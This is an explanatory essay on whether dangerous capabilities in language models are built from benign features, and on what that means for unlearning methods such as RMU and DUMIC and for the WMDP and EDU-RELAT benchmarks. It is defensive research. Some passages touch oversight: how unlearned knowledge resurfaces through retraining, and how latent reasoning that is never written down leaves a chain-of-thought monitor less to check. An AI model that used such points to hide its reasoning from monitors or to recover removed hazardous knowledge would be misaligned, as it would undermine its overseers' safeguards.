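# When harmful capabilities are compositions of individually benign internal features

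## What it means for a dangerous capability to be built from harmless parts

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing chosen knowledge from a trained AI model while keeping the rest. Computer scientists first worked on it to protect privacy, so that a company could remove one person's data from a model on request. More recently they have tried it on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because the text these models learn from includes material that could help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer system. Developers already train chatbots to refuse requests for such help, but users keep finding ways round the refusals, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it however the request is worded.

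Unlearning of this kind assumes that the dangerous knowledge is a distinct thing inside the network that an engineer could find and remove. Some researchers doubt this. According to the composition claim, a dangerous capability might consist of features, facts or weights that are each harmless and also serve harmless uses, such as ordinary chemistry combined with ordinary planning. The rival dedicated-mechanism claim is that some features or weights serve only the harmful capability, so they could be removed without impairing other capabilities. Understanding either claim requires a rough picture of how a language model stores information.

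### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the lists using weights, which are numbers fixed during training. The intermediate lists are the model's activations, and unlike the weights, they change with each input. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) treats each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, called the activation space, and a single coordinate of a layer as a neuron.

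A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. If the model reads about a red square, its activation might contain a certain amount of a "red" direction and a certain amount of a "square" direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the general idea as a sum:

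$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here h(x) is the activation for input x, each φ is the direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature on this input. The survey's criteria also include a causal link, meaning that turning a feature up or down should change what the model does with the corresponding concept.

The claim that a dangerous capability is composed of harmless features depends on what counts as one feature, which is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark that "cat" and "car" look like two features, whereas "cat plus car" looks like a mixture, but they do not commit to a definition that separates the two cases. They lean towards defining a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. By that definition, a property could be a mixture in the small model under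 study and still count as a feature because a larger model would devote a neuron to it, so the composition claim might hold for one model but not its successor.

A space with n dimensions can hold far more than n features, provided that few of them are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

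Features packed together in this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and Levine calculates that if two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, a reading along either direction gives 1.31 rather than 1. That is a large error, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles, so any two of them interfere very little. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that a single layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons while later layers still read them easily.

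These results are about toy networks and mathematics. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they list representations that do not behave like straight directions. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are the usual evidence for superposition, but they can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

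Superposition is also easy to mistake for composition. In superposition, unrelated features overlap because the model has more features than dimensions, whereas composition concerns what a capability consists of. A model could have a feature that served only a harmful purpose, and superposition would still make it hard to remove without affecting other features whose directions partly overlap with it. The direction itself may also be estimated poorly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may pick up whatever else tends to occur in those examples. So if an engineer removes a direction and the model loses harmless knowledge, that alone does not prove that the harmful capability was made of harmless parts.

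### From pieces of knowledge to capabilities

A capability differs from a piece of knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The capability to plan a rail journey through six capitals draws on many such facts, as well as a sense of distance, arithmetic and the habit of checking a plan against a timetable, so no single sentence in the training data contains it.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper also led by Fazl Barez, applies this distinction to dangerous capabilities. Barez and colleagues describe knowledge, such as a particular fact or pattern, as typically localised. They argue that capabilities arise from the interaction of many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields, and are therefore spread more widely through a model's parameters. Harmful capabilities can thus emerge "from combinations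 of seemingly harmless knowledge". A model that has unlearned a hazardous topic may rebuild the capability by recombining the knowledge it was allowed to keep. In their computer security example, a model reconstructs attack techniques from basic programming concepts.

The paper ranks the targets of unlearning by difficulty. Individual training examples are the easiest because they can be identified. General knowledge scattered over many documents is harder, and knowledge that is safe in one context but dangerous in another is harder still. The hardest targets are capabilities that arise from several basic competencies together and can't be traced to particular examples. Privacy requests are at the easy end, so the paper rates privacy as the most viable use of unlearning. For the hardest targets, it adds that deleting a model's detailed understanding of security flaws can weaken a safeguard,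 because the model may need that understanding to recognise and avoid them.

The paper makes an argument about open problems and reports no experiments. It mostly cites evidence that supposedly unlearned knowledge resurfaces when someone trains the model further or attacks it. This is a problem for unlearning, but it doesn't show that harmful capabilities are built from benign parts. A harmful capability stored separately from everything else would resurface just as readily if the unlearning method had only hidden it.

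### Three versions of the composition claim

The phrase "built from harmless parts" can mean at least three things, and an experiment that bears on one may be irrelevant to another.

In the **facts version**, the parts are harmless statements that together imply a harmful one. Suppose a model knows that Anna is Ben's mother and that Ben is Clara's father, and an engineer deletes the fact that Anna is Clara's grandmother. Any model that can reason about families will work out the deleted fact from the other two. This version concerns logic more than neural networks, since it would hold even if each fact were stored in a separate part of the weights.

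In the **features version**, the parts are features in the sense introduced above, and the harmful capability arises when several of them are active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a harmless example in which colour has only two dimensions, red along one and blue along the other, so purple is their sum, the point (1, 1). Subtracting everything along the purple direction sends purple to zero, but it also moves pure red from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), so red loses half its strength and gains a negative amount of blue. Deleting red instead leaves purple looking blue and also removes scarlet and crimson. A check that acts only when red and blue are both high would preserve each colour on its own, but anyone able to disable the check could still make purple.

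In the **weights version**, the parts are the model's weights. The model might even have a distinct feature for the harmful topic, but the weights that compute it are also used for harmless computations. The more those computations depend on the shared weights, the more damage we should expect from changing them.

According to the dedicated-mechanism claim, none of this is true of at least some capabilities. The table lists what to expect under each position when someone tries to remove the capability.

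| Claim | If an engineer targets only the harmful item | What complete removal would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Facts version | The model can infer the item again from what remains | At least one harmless fact on every line of reasoning that leads to it |
| Features version | No separate feature turns up; only the combination is distinctive | One or more harmless features |
| Weights version | The capability weakens, and neighbouring tasks weaken with it | Some ability at every task that relies on the same weights |
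| Dedicated mechanism | The capability goes and other tasks keep their level | Little or nothing |

The dedicated-mechanism claim also implies that if the mechanism is really gone, teaching the model the capability again should take as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

Recent work gives that claim some support. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers deleted ("pruned") weights they had linked to harmful responses. Harmful output fell sharply, while the models kept most of their ability to recognise harmful requests, explain what was wrong with them and refuse them. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a given layer, block or neuron. They traced harmful output to the later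 layers and, within those layers, to a small set of neurons that act as a gate.

Both results concern the step at which a model produces a harmful answer. The pruning study found that one mechanism serves many types of harm, so it is unlikely to hold the facts of any particular field. When the researchers trained the pruned models on harmful examples, most of the ability to generate such answers returned. They took this as a sign that much of the underlying knowledge had survived, although some of the retrained models reproduced only the form of a harmful answer, without usable content. A model may therefore have a dedicated mechanism for producing harmful answers but none for the knowledge those answers draw on.

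### Forget sets, retain sets and what a perfect result would be

An engineer who wants a model to unlearn something normally starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge that should go, and the retain set contains examples of what should stay. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual recipe in its general form: choose new weights θ that minimise

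$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The forget term is low when the model does badly on the forget set by some chosen measure. The retain term is low when the model still does well on everything else, and λ sets the weight of the retain term. This method uses less compute to approximate the ideal procedure, which is retraining the model from scratch without the forget set.

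*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) argues that the field has been using the word "unlearning" for two different goals. Untraining undoes the effect of the particular examples in the forget set. Ideally, it produces the model that would have resulted from training on all the other data. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, treats the forget set as a sample of a concept or behaviour and tries to remove the whole concept or behaviour. The ideal result is a model that never saw any instance of it.

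They illustrate the gap with a model that classifies circles, stars and other shapes, and a forget set of two circles and one star. A perfectly untrained model still classifies the two circles correctly, because many other circles remain in its training data, but it fails on the star because few other stars remain. A model that has unlearned circles and stars fails on both. Removing dangerous knowledge from a language model is an unlearning problem, since nobody can list every passage that conveys it.

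Composition is a problem for this ideal. If the facts version holds, a model that never saw a hazardous passage could still reach the hazardous conclusion from permitted ones, so perfect unlearning by this definition would leave the capability in place. Excluding the premises too would mean excluding textbook science. Triantafillou and colleagues recognise a similar limit, applying their definition only where it makes sense to remove a well-defined subset of the training data. They set aside general capabilities such as detecting edges in an image, which may arise from many different examples and have no natural subset to remove. A composed capability seems to lack such a subset too, which makes it much more like edge detection than like circles.

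### Suppression and removal

Even when the target is clear, an unlearned model can fail to show the knowledge for two reasons. The knowledge may be suppressed, meaning it no longer appears in the model's answers but is still in the weights, or it may be removed from the weights, in which case the model would have to learn it again from outside. Ordinary question-and-answer tests cannot distinguish suppression from removal, so researchers use relearning tests, which train the unlearned model further and measure how quickly the knowledge returns.

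*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by whether they aim for suppression or true removal. It calls suppression more pragmatic, because true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which takes a lot of computation and may make the model less useful in general. Methods intended to remove knowledge can also end up only suppressing it. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) examined 12 major unlearning methods for image classifiers. They located the internal features specific to a forgotten class of images and steered the model's activations along them. With most of the methods, the model recovered a large share of the supposedly forgotten information, so unlearning had changed the model's final decision but left the underlying representation in place. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) similarly describes language models in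 which some layers filter out harmful content while the knowledge remains in the parameters.

How much this matters depends on who has access to the weights. If a company runs a model on its own servers and only lets users prompt it, suppression that withstands clever prompting may be enough. Suppression offers much less protection once anyone can download the model and train it further.

Whether an intervention suppressed a dangerous capability or removed it is a separate question from whether the capability was built from harmless parts. The two questions are connected when the parts are features inside the model, because the only intervention that leaves those features intact is a check on their combination, which suppresses the capability without removing it.

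### WMDP and RMU

Much of the later evidence comes from experiments that use a benchmark and a method introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25 percent on average. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a total cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

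The benchmark is called a "proxy" because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous. Its questions instead test knowledge that leads to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it, or forms part of it. The design divides knowledge into three levels: general knowledge that a model should keep, hazardous knowledge, and a band between them from which the questions come. The rationale is that removing the middle band should also remove much of the hazardous knowledge.

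According to the WMDP paper, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the pieces in the right sequence. WMDP therefore measures pieces of knowledge and not the ability to combine them, which is the source of danger under the composition claim. Because some components have legitimate uses, the benchmark concentrates on those that are mainly offensive. Doing well on WMDP therefore shows that an unlearning method can deal with the least innocent components, but not that it can deal with ordinary chemistry or programming.

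The method that came with the benchmark is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on activations at one chosen layer. For hazardous text, RMU pushes the activations towards a fixed random direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

For harmless text, it holds them close to where they were in the original model:

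$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

M(t) is the activation at token t, in the model under modification ("updated") or in an untouched copy ("frozen"). The vector **u** has length 1, and the number c scales it up. L with a subscript f or r is the length of the text in tokens, and the sums average the squared distance over it. Training minimises the two together, as

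$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

with α weighting the harmless side. On hazardous text the later layers then receive a large, meaningless signal that they cannot process properly. Neither term measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, to check for other changes. The figures are percentages of correct answers before and after unlearning.

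| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

On Zephyr-7B, three older methods left the biology score between 44 and 60 percent, yet lowered MMLU scores by 7 to 17 points. RMU was a clear advance over them, and its small overall losses seem at first to support the dedicated-mechanism claim.

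The losses behind these averages were uneven. Zephyr kept its college biology and college computer science, but its scores dropped steeply in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the forget set, where it also lost introductory material that nobody had meant to remove. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to their retain set, which was Wikipedia text and so gave the method no guidance on how to separate virology from bioweapons. They had prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing, but RMU worked better without them, because text so close to the forget set risked reteaching the model what it had unlearned. We would expect this if the harmful and harmless parts of a subject share facts or weights, but it is far from proof that they do. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the harm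 to general capabilities.

It is unclear whether RMU removes knowledge or only hides it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers off the unlearned model's activations. These did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. Yet RMU had changed only three layers, and they conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Barez and colleagues cite a later analysis that also suggests obfuscation, in which a significant part of RMU's effect comes from noise that the altered model adds to its own activations when it detects a hazardous context.

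## Forbidden facts that follow from permitted ones

Suppose a language model has learned two facts, A and B, that together imply a third, C, and an engineer wants to remove only C. Deleting C alone won't work because the model can still infer it from A and B. The engineer must also remove A or B, disable the model's ability to draw inferences, or make that ability fail only for C.

Forgetting a premise means giving up knowledge that the engineer wanted to keep. To stop the model from inferring that Anna is Clara's grandmother, the engineer has to remove either the fact that Anna is Ben's mother or the fact that Ben is Clara's father. How serious the loss is depends on what else that premise is used for. If hardly anyone would ever ask about it, the loss is trivial, but if it is a basic principle of chemistry, the model gets worse at chemistry in general.

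Completely disabling a model's ability to draw inferences would block C, but it would also remove most of what makes the model useful. Nobody proposes doing this deliberately, although aggressive unlearning sometimes comes close to it by accident.

The patch is harder to judge. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and "combine any two facts except these two" is more complicated than "combine any two facts". We might therefore expect a patch to be either so shallow that rewording the question or a little further training bypasses it, or so broad that it impairs other inferences. This expectation may not hold, since language models do learn many exceptions, such as irregular plurals. A patch also controls only what the model infers, so a user who can get A and B from the model can still draw the conclusion alone. This is easy with family relations, but if the inference takes rare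 expertise, a model that refuses to make it still withholds something valuable.

The argument is weak for rare facts with few connections to anything else. Nothing else a model knows implies a private person's telephone number. Few facts are that isolated, though. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to forget who runs a certain company. The model may still know who oversees the company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. None of these clues proves the answer, but together they make it easy to guess.

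### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned the argument into a definition that researchers can test. They write each fact as a triple of an object, a relation and another object, and call the set of facts in the model its knowledge base, K. A set of rules, R, specifies which facts follow from which. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), is K plus everything that the rules can derive from it, including what they can derive from earlier derivations. If an unlearning method removes the set of facts U, it has deeply unlearned the target fact k when

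$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ R)$$

In words, nobody can deduce k from the remaining facts. If k is gone but still follows from them, the unlearning is superficial.

Their example has three facts about a fictitious family:

- k: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- a: Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- b: Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

The relevant rule is

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

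With Camila as X, Xavier as Z and Wyatt as Y, the left side of the rule is b and a, and the right side is k. If a method deletes only k, k still follows from a and b. Deleting k and either a or b prevents this, because the rule needs both. Deleting all three also works, but removes one more fact than necessary.

A deep unlearning set is minimal if the model can't recover k once the whole set is removed, but could if any part of it were left in place. There can be more than one such set, as {k, a} and {k, b} show. The engineer can't use logic to choose whether the model should forget Wyatt's father or Camila's husband, so someone has to decide which fact matters less.

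Premises can themselves be inferred from other facts, which makes the sets grow. Suppose the model also knows that Wyatt has a brother and that the brother's father is Xavier. Deleting a is no longer enough, because the model can infer Wyatt's father from his brother's, so one of the two facts about the brother has to be deleted too. The set {k, b} still works. In the dataset that Wu and colleagues built, preventing the model from inferring a single fact can require deleting more than ten facts, and for over half of the facts their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

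They score a method on two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method has removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model retains. In the three-fact example, deleting only k gives a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. Deleting all three facts gives a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0, because the one fact worth keeping is gone. By these definitions, only a recall of exactly 1 counts as deep unlearning, since at any lower recall the target can still be deduced from what the model retains.

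### What happens when a method sees only the target

The dataset, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 fictitious people through 400 facts about family relationships and 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs), with 48 rules linking the family relationships. Wu and colleagues trained four language models on these facts and then tried to make them forget 55 of the family facts, one at a time. They used four methods:

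- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at producing the target.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does this more gently by limiting how far the model drifts from the original.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the target, then moves the original's weights the opposite way.
- Who's Harry Potter, named after its first demonstration, also trains such a copy, but uses it to lower the probability of the words the copy favours.

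Each method has a setting that controls how hard it forgets. The table gives the average accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. The best result, gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, still removed about 23 percent of the model's other facts to unlearn a single target. In superficial unlearning, gradient ascent removed the target with little loss of other facts. When gradient ascent had to reach the higher recall, the two Llama models kept more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family facts, which were closer to the target.

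These scores are poor, but Wu and colleagues gave the methods only the target fact, not the premises that support it. The experiment shows that trying to make a model forget C doesn't also make it forget the right premises. A method given the right premises to remove might do better.

### Cutting the supporting facts

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUMIC, a procedure that finds those premises and puts the first of the three options into practice. In the paper's example from the Harry Potter novels, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

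DUMIC starts by prompting the model for facts about the target's subject, then for facts about each person or thing in the answers, until a chain of facts reaches the target's object. It also decodes names from the model's intermediate layers, because a relevant name may be active there without appearing in the answer. On Gemma4-31B, one of the two models tested, this decoding raised the share of targets with at least one usable chain from 76 to 93 percent. Another language model then checks whether each chain supports the target, since a chain can link two people without implying anything about their relationship.

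What remains is a network of supporting facts, with many routes from subject to object. The last step is a minimum cut, a standard technique for blocking every route through a network at the lowest total cost. The cost c(t) of deleting a fact t is the model's confidence in it, so DUMIC chooses

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t)$$

from all the sets C that block every route it has found. An ordinary unlearning method then trains the model to forget the target and the facts in the cut.

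The researchers picked 100 facts from the novels with especially many supporting chains and compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets with all their supporting facts, and the targets with only the cut. Their forgetting score for a chain is highest if the model now gets any fact on it wrong, and otherwise measures how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact has dropped. A second score is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer hasn't changed. The results below are for a version of NPO that also trains on material to keep.

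| Forget set | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts | Gemma4-31B: forgetting | Gemma4-31B: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and the cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

For Qwen, the cut was clearly better than both alternatives. It brought the forgetting score to between 0.88 and 0.94 across all five unlearning methods, though the score on nearby facts was 6 to 14 points lower than with forgetting the targets alone. For Gemma, no method got a forgetting score above 0.70 with the cut. Using gradient ascent on all of Gemma's supporting facts produced perfect forgetting, but it reduced the scores on nearby facts and on a separate reasoning test to zero. Gemma's score on MMLU, the broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 0.76 to 0.74, so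 the model lost reasoning ability and knowledge of the novels but largely kept its general knowledge.

The measured damage also omits the premises that DUMIC deletes on purpose, because the nearby facts exclude everything in the supporting network. The cut tends to remove facts the model is unsure of, which aren't necessarily the ones people would miss least. This hardly matters for the Weasley family tree, but if the cut removed textbook biology, the same scores could look fine even though the model had lost something valuable.

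The approach also gets weaker as the list of forbidden facts grows. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more of the routes to the additional targets. If so, this is a serious limitation for hazardous knowledge, where the list would be long and nobody would have a complete account of the subject to check it against.

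### Reaching a forgotten fact by other questions

Earlier tests of multi-hop questions, which take more than one step to answer, mostly used chains in which one fact leads to the next. The benchmark in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) has questions with six logical structures, based on facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. The paper tests six unlearning methods on three models. It defines forget quality as the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls from its level before unlearning, so 100 means the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including those for RMU, the method that scrambles activations on hazardous text.

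| What the question requires | Gradient ascent | Task vector | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the fact directly | 72.0 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
| Following a chain of facts | 82.8 | 63.5 | 33.0 |
| Applying a general rule to a case | 76.7 | 52.7 | 6.8 |
| Recognising something under another name | 69.1 | 39.8 | 81.6 |
| Finding what meets several conditions | 74.7 | 69.4 | 87.9 |
| Ruling out the alternatives | 33.3 | 34.9 | 81.3 |
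| Reasoning back from a consequence that fails | 88.6 | 27.6 | 10.6 |

For all three methods here, chains leaked less than direct questions did, so indirect questions don't always extract more from a model. But each method did much worse on some other structure, and that structure differed between methods, so a benchmark with only direct and chain questions could make a method look far safer than it is. One of the other methods made Llama more accurate on three of the structures than it had been before unlearning.

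This benchmark bears less directly on composition than EDU-RELAT does. In a typical question, the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the model has to name the continent where he held citizenship. A correct answer uses the forgotten fact as a step rather than deriving it from permitted premises, so it mainly suggests that unlearning suppressed the fact but left it stored in the model. Qian and colleagues also found that recovery techniques that supply no new information brought back many of the forgotten answers, often more for multi-hop questions than for direct ones. This also points to suppression.

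### How well models combine what they know

Deductive closure assumes a perfect reasoner with fixed rules, but real models differ from that ideal. Sometimes they can infer more than the rules allow. No rule covers birthplaces, but EDU-RELAT usually gives a child the same birthplace as a parent, so a model that had forgotten where Wyatt was born could make a good guess from Xavier's birthplace. In other cases, the rules allow conclusions that may be false. Camila's husband may be Wyatt's father without Camila being his mother, since Wyatt could be her stepson. Two of the listed rules even count a person's son-in-law or daughter-in-law as that person's own child.

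Wei and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with degrees of confidence. In their example, unlearning has removed the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but the model retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. These facts make it likely but not certain that Mount Fuji is a volcano, because meteorites form craters too. They collect the related facts that the unlearned model affirms with enough confidence, then use a stronger language model, checked against human judges, to rate how firmly these facts support the target fact. By this standard, the usual tests overestimated how well unlearning had worked. Even related facts that the model held with low confidence could help considerably in inferring the target fact.

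Even if two facts together imply a third, a model that learned them in different places may not combine them. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can infer a hidden quantity from evidence scattered across their training data. Later experiments suggest that this ability depends heavily on how the model learned the facts and on whether it is allowed to reason in writing before it answers (chain of thought).

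In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training data included worked examples of combining such facts, but the test asked about people for whom the data contained only the separate facts. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, the models did well if they could reason in writing, but no better than chance if they had to answer at once, although they had learned both facts. Results improved when the two facts appeared in the same training document or when one of them was real. For example, a Llama model that had learned an invented person's favourite programming language was right about 20 percent of the time, without reasoning in writing, on questions such as who created that language.

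Smaller experiments suggest an explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on single facts and some two-step questions. It learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from the group used to build the training questions, but otherwise stayed near chance. The lower layers identified the linking entity (Hay, in the earlier example), but for facts seen only singly, the upper layers had learned to output an answer that was already formed and could not look up the next fact. A looped design, which passes the activations through the same layers twice, largely fixed this. But in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every token, as real language models do, and found that both a standard and a looped model answered almost no two-step questions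 whose linking entity had not appeared in any two-step training example.

Large models have nevertheless improved quickly on facts from their original training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models immediately answer questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of two-step questions and 3.9 percent of three-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 and 34 percent, but only with meaningless filler text after the question, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its results. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

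That limit also moved later in 2026. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tested two OpenAI models on 24 prompts and estimated that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol could manage two or three steps and GPT-6 Astra four or five. One question required a model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30 percent of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70 percent and Sol zero. Astra scored 20 percent on a still longer version that started from Einstein's birthplace. The test was small and informal, but the questions were new, so the models probably hadn't memorised the answers. Subramani suspects that Astra's looped design helps, which would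 fit the result from Zhang and colleagues' small models.

For unlearning, the results with written reasoning matter most, because anyone who wants a forbidden conclusion will normally let the model reason in writing. Deductive closure is then a reasonable approximation of what a capable model can infer over two or three steps. The results without written reasoning matter for a possible patch, in which a developer could leave A and B in the model and have a monitor stop it when its written reasoning approaches C. As models do more steps without writing them down, the monitor has less of their reasoning to check.

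### From one deduction to a capability

All these tests make the task easier than it would be in practice, because the question specifies which facts to combine. For example, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" makes clear that the answer depends on who Russ's spouse is and where that person was born. Someone trying to rebuild a missing piece of technical knowledge may not know which facts are relevant, and finding them can be most of the work.

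A practical capability also takes much more than one deduction. The rail journey through six capitals requires dozens of facts and decisions in the right order. If a plan had twenty steps, each 90 percent reliable, and nothing caught the mistakes, it would succeed about 12 percent of the time. A model that checks its work would do better, but the fact that it can easily identify a grandmother from two parent relationships is still weak evidence that it can recover a long procedure.

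Longer procedures also give the engineer more places to intervene. If a capability needs thirty ingredients and has no substitute for any of them, removing one is enough, and the obvious choice is the one with the fewest harmless uses. The three-option argument still holds, but the first option then sacrifices little useful knowledge. It sacrifices a lot only if every ingredient is widely useful, or if the specialised ones have so many substitutes that the engineer would have to delete a large part of the field to block them all. Results from family trees can't show which of these is true of dangerous capabilities, and Qian and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusions to factual knowledge.

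## What researchers see when they read a model's internal features

Researchers have looked inside real models to find out whether a dangerous capability has a specialised ingredient or only widely useful ones, because they can't answer this by logic alone. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as the sum of a few directions from a long list.

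### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x and calculates how strongly each entry in the SAE's list, or dictionary, is present in it:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The W and b terms are numbers that the SAE learns in training, and σ turns negative results into zero, so most entries end up inactive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active entries:

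$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers. One SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 49,152 entries for activations of 768 numbers.

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large body of text, collect its activations and adjust the SAE to minimise

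$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty equal to the total strength of the active entries, so it falls when the SAE uses fewer or weaker ones. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries.

To find out what an entry stands for, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have a language model describe those passages. If the passages are all about trains, they label the entry "trains". Many papers call the entry a feature, but *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls it a latent, to distinguish what the SAE has learned from a feature of the data.

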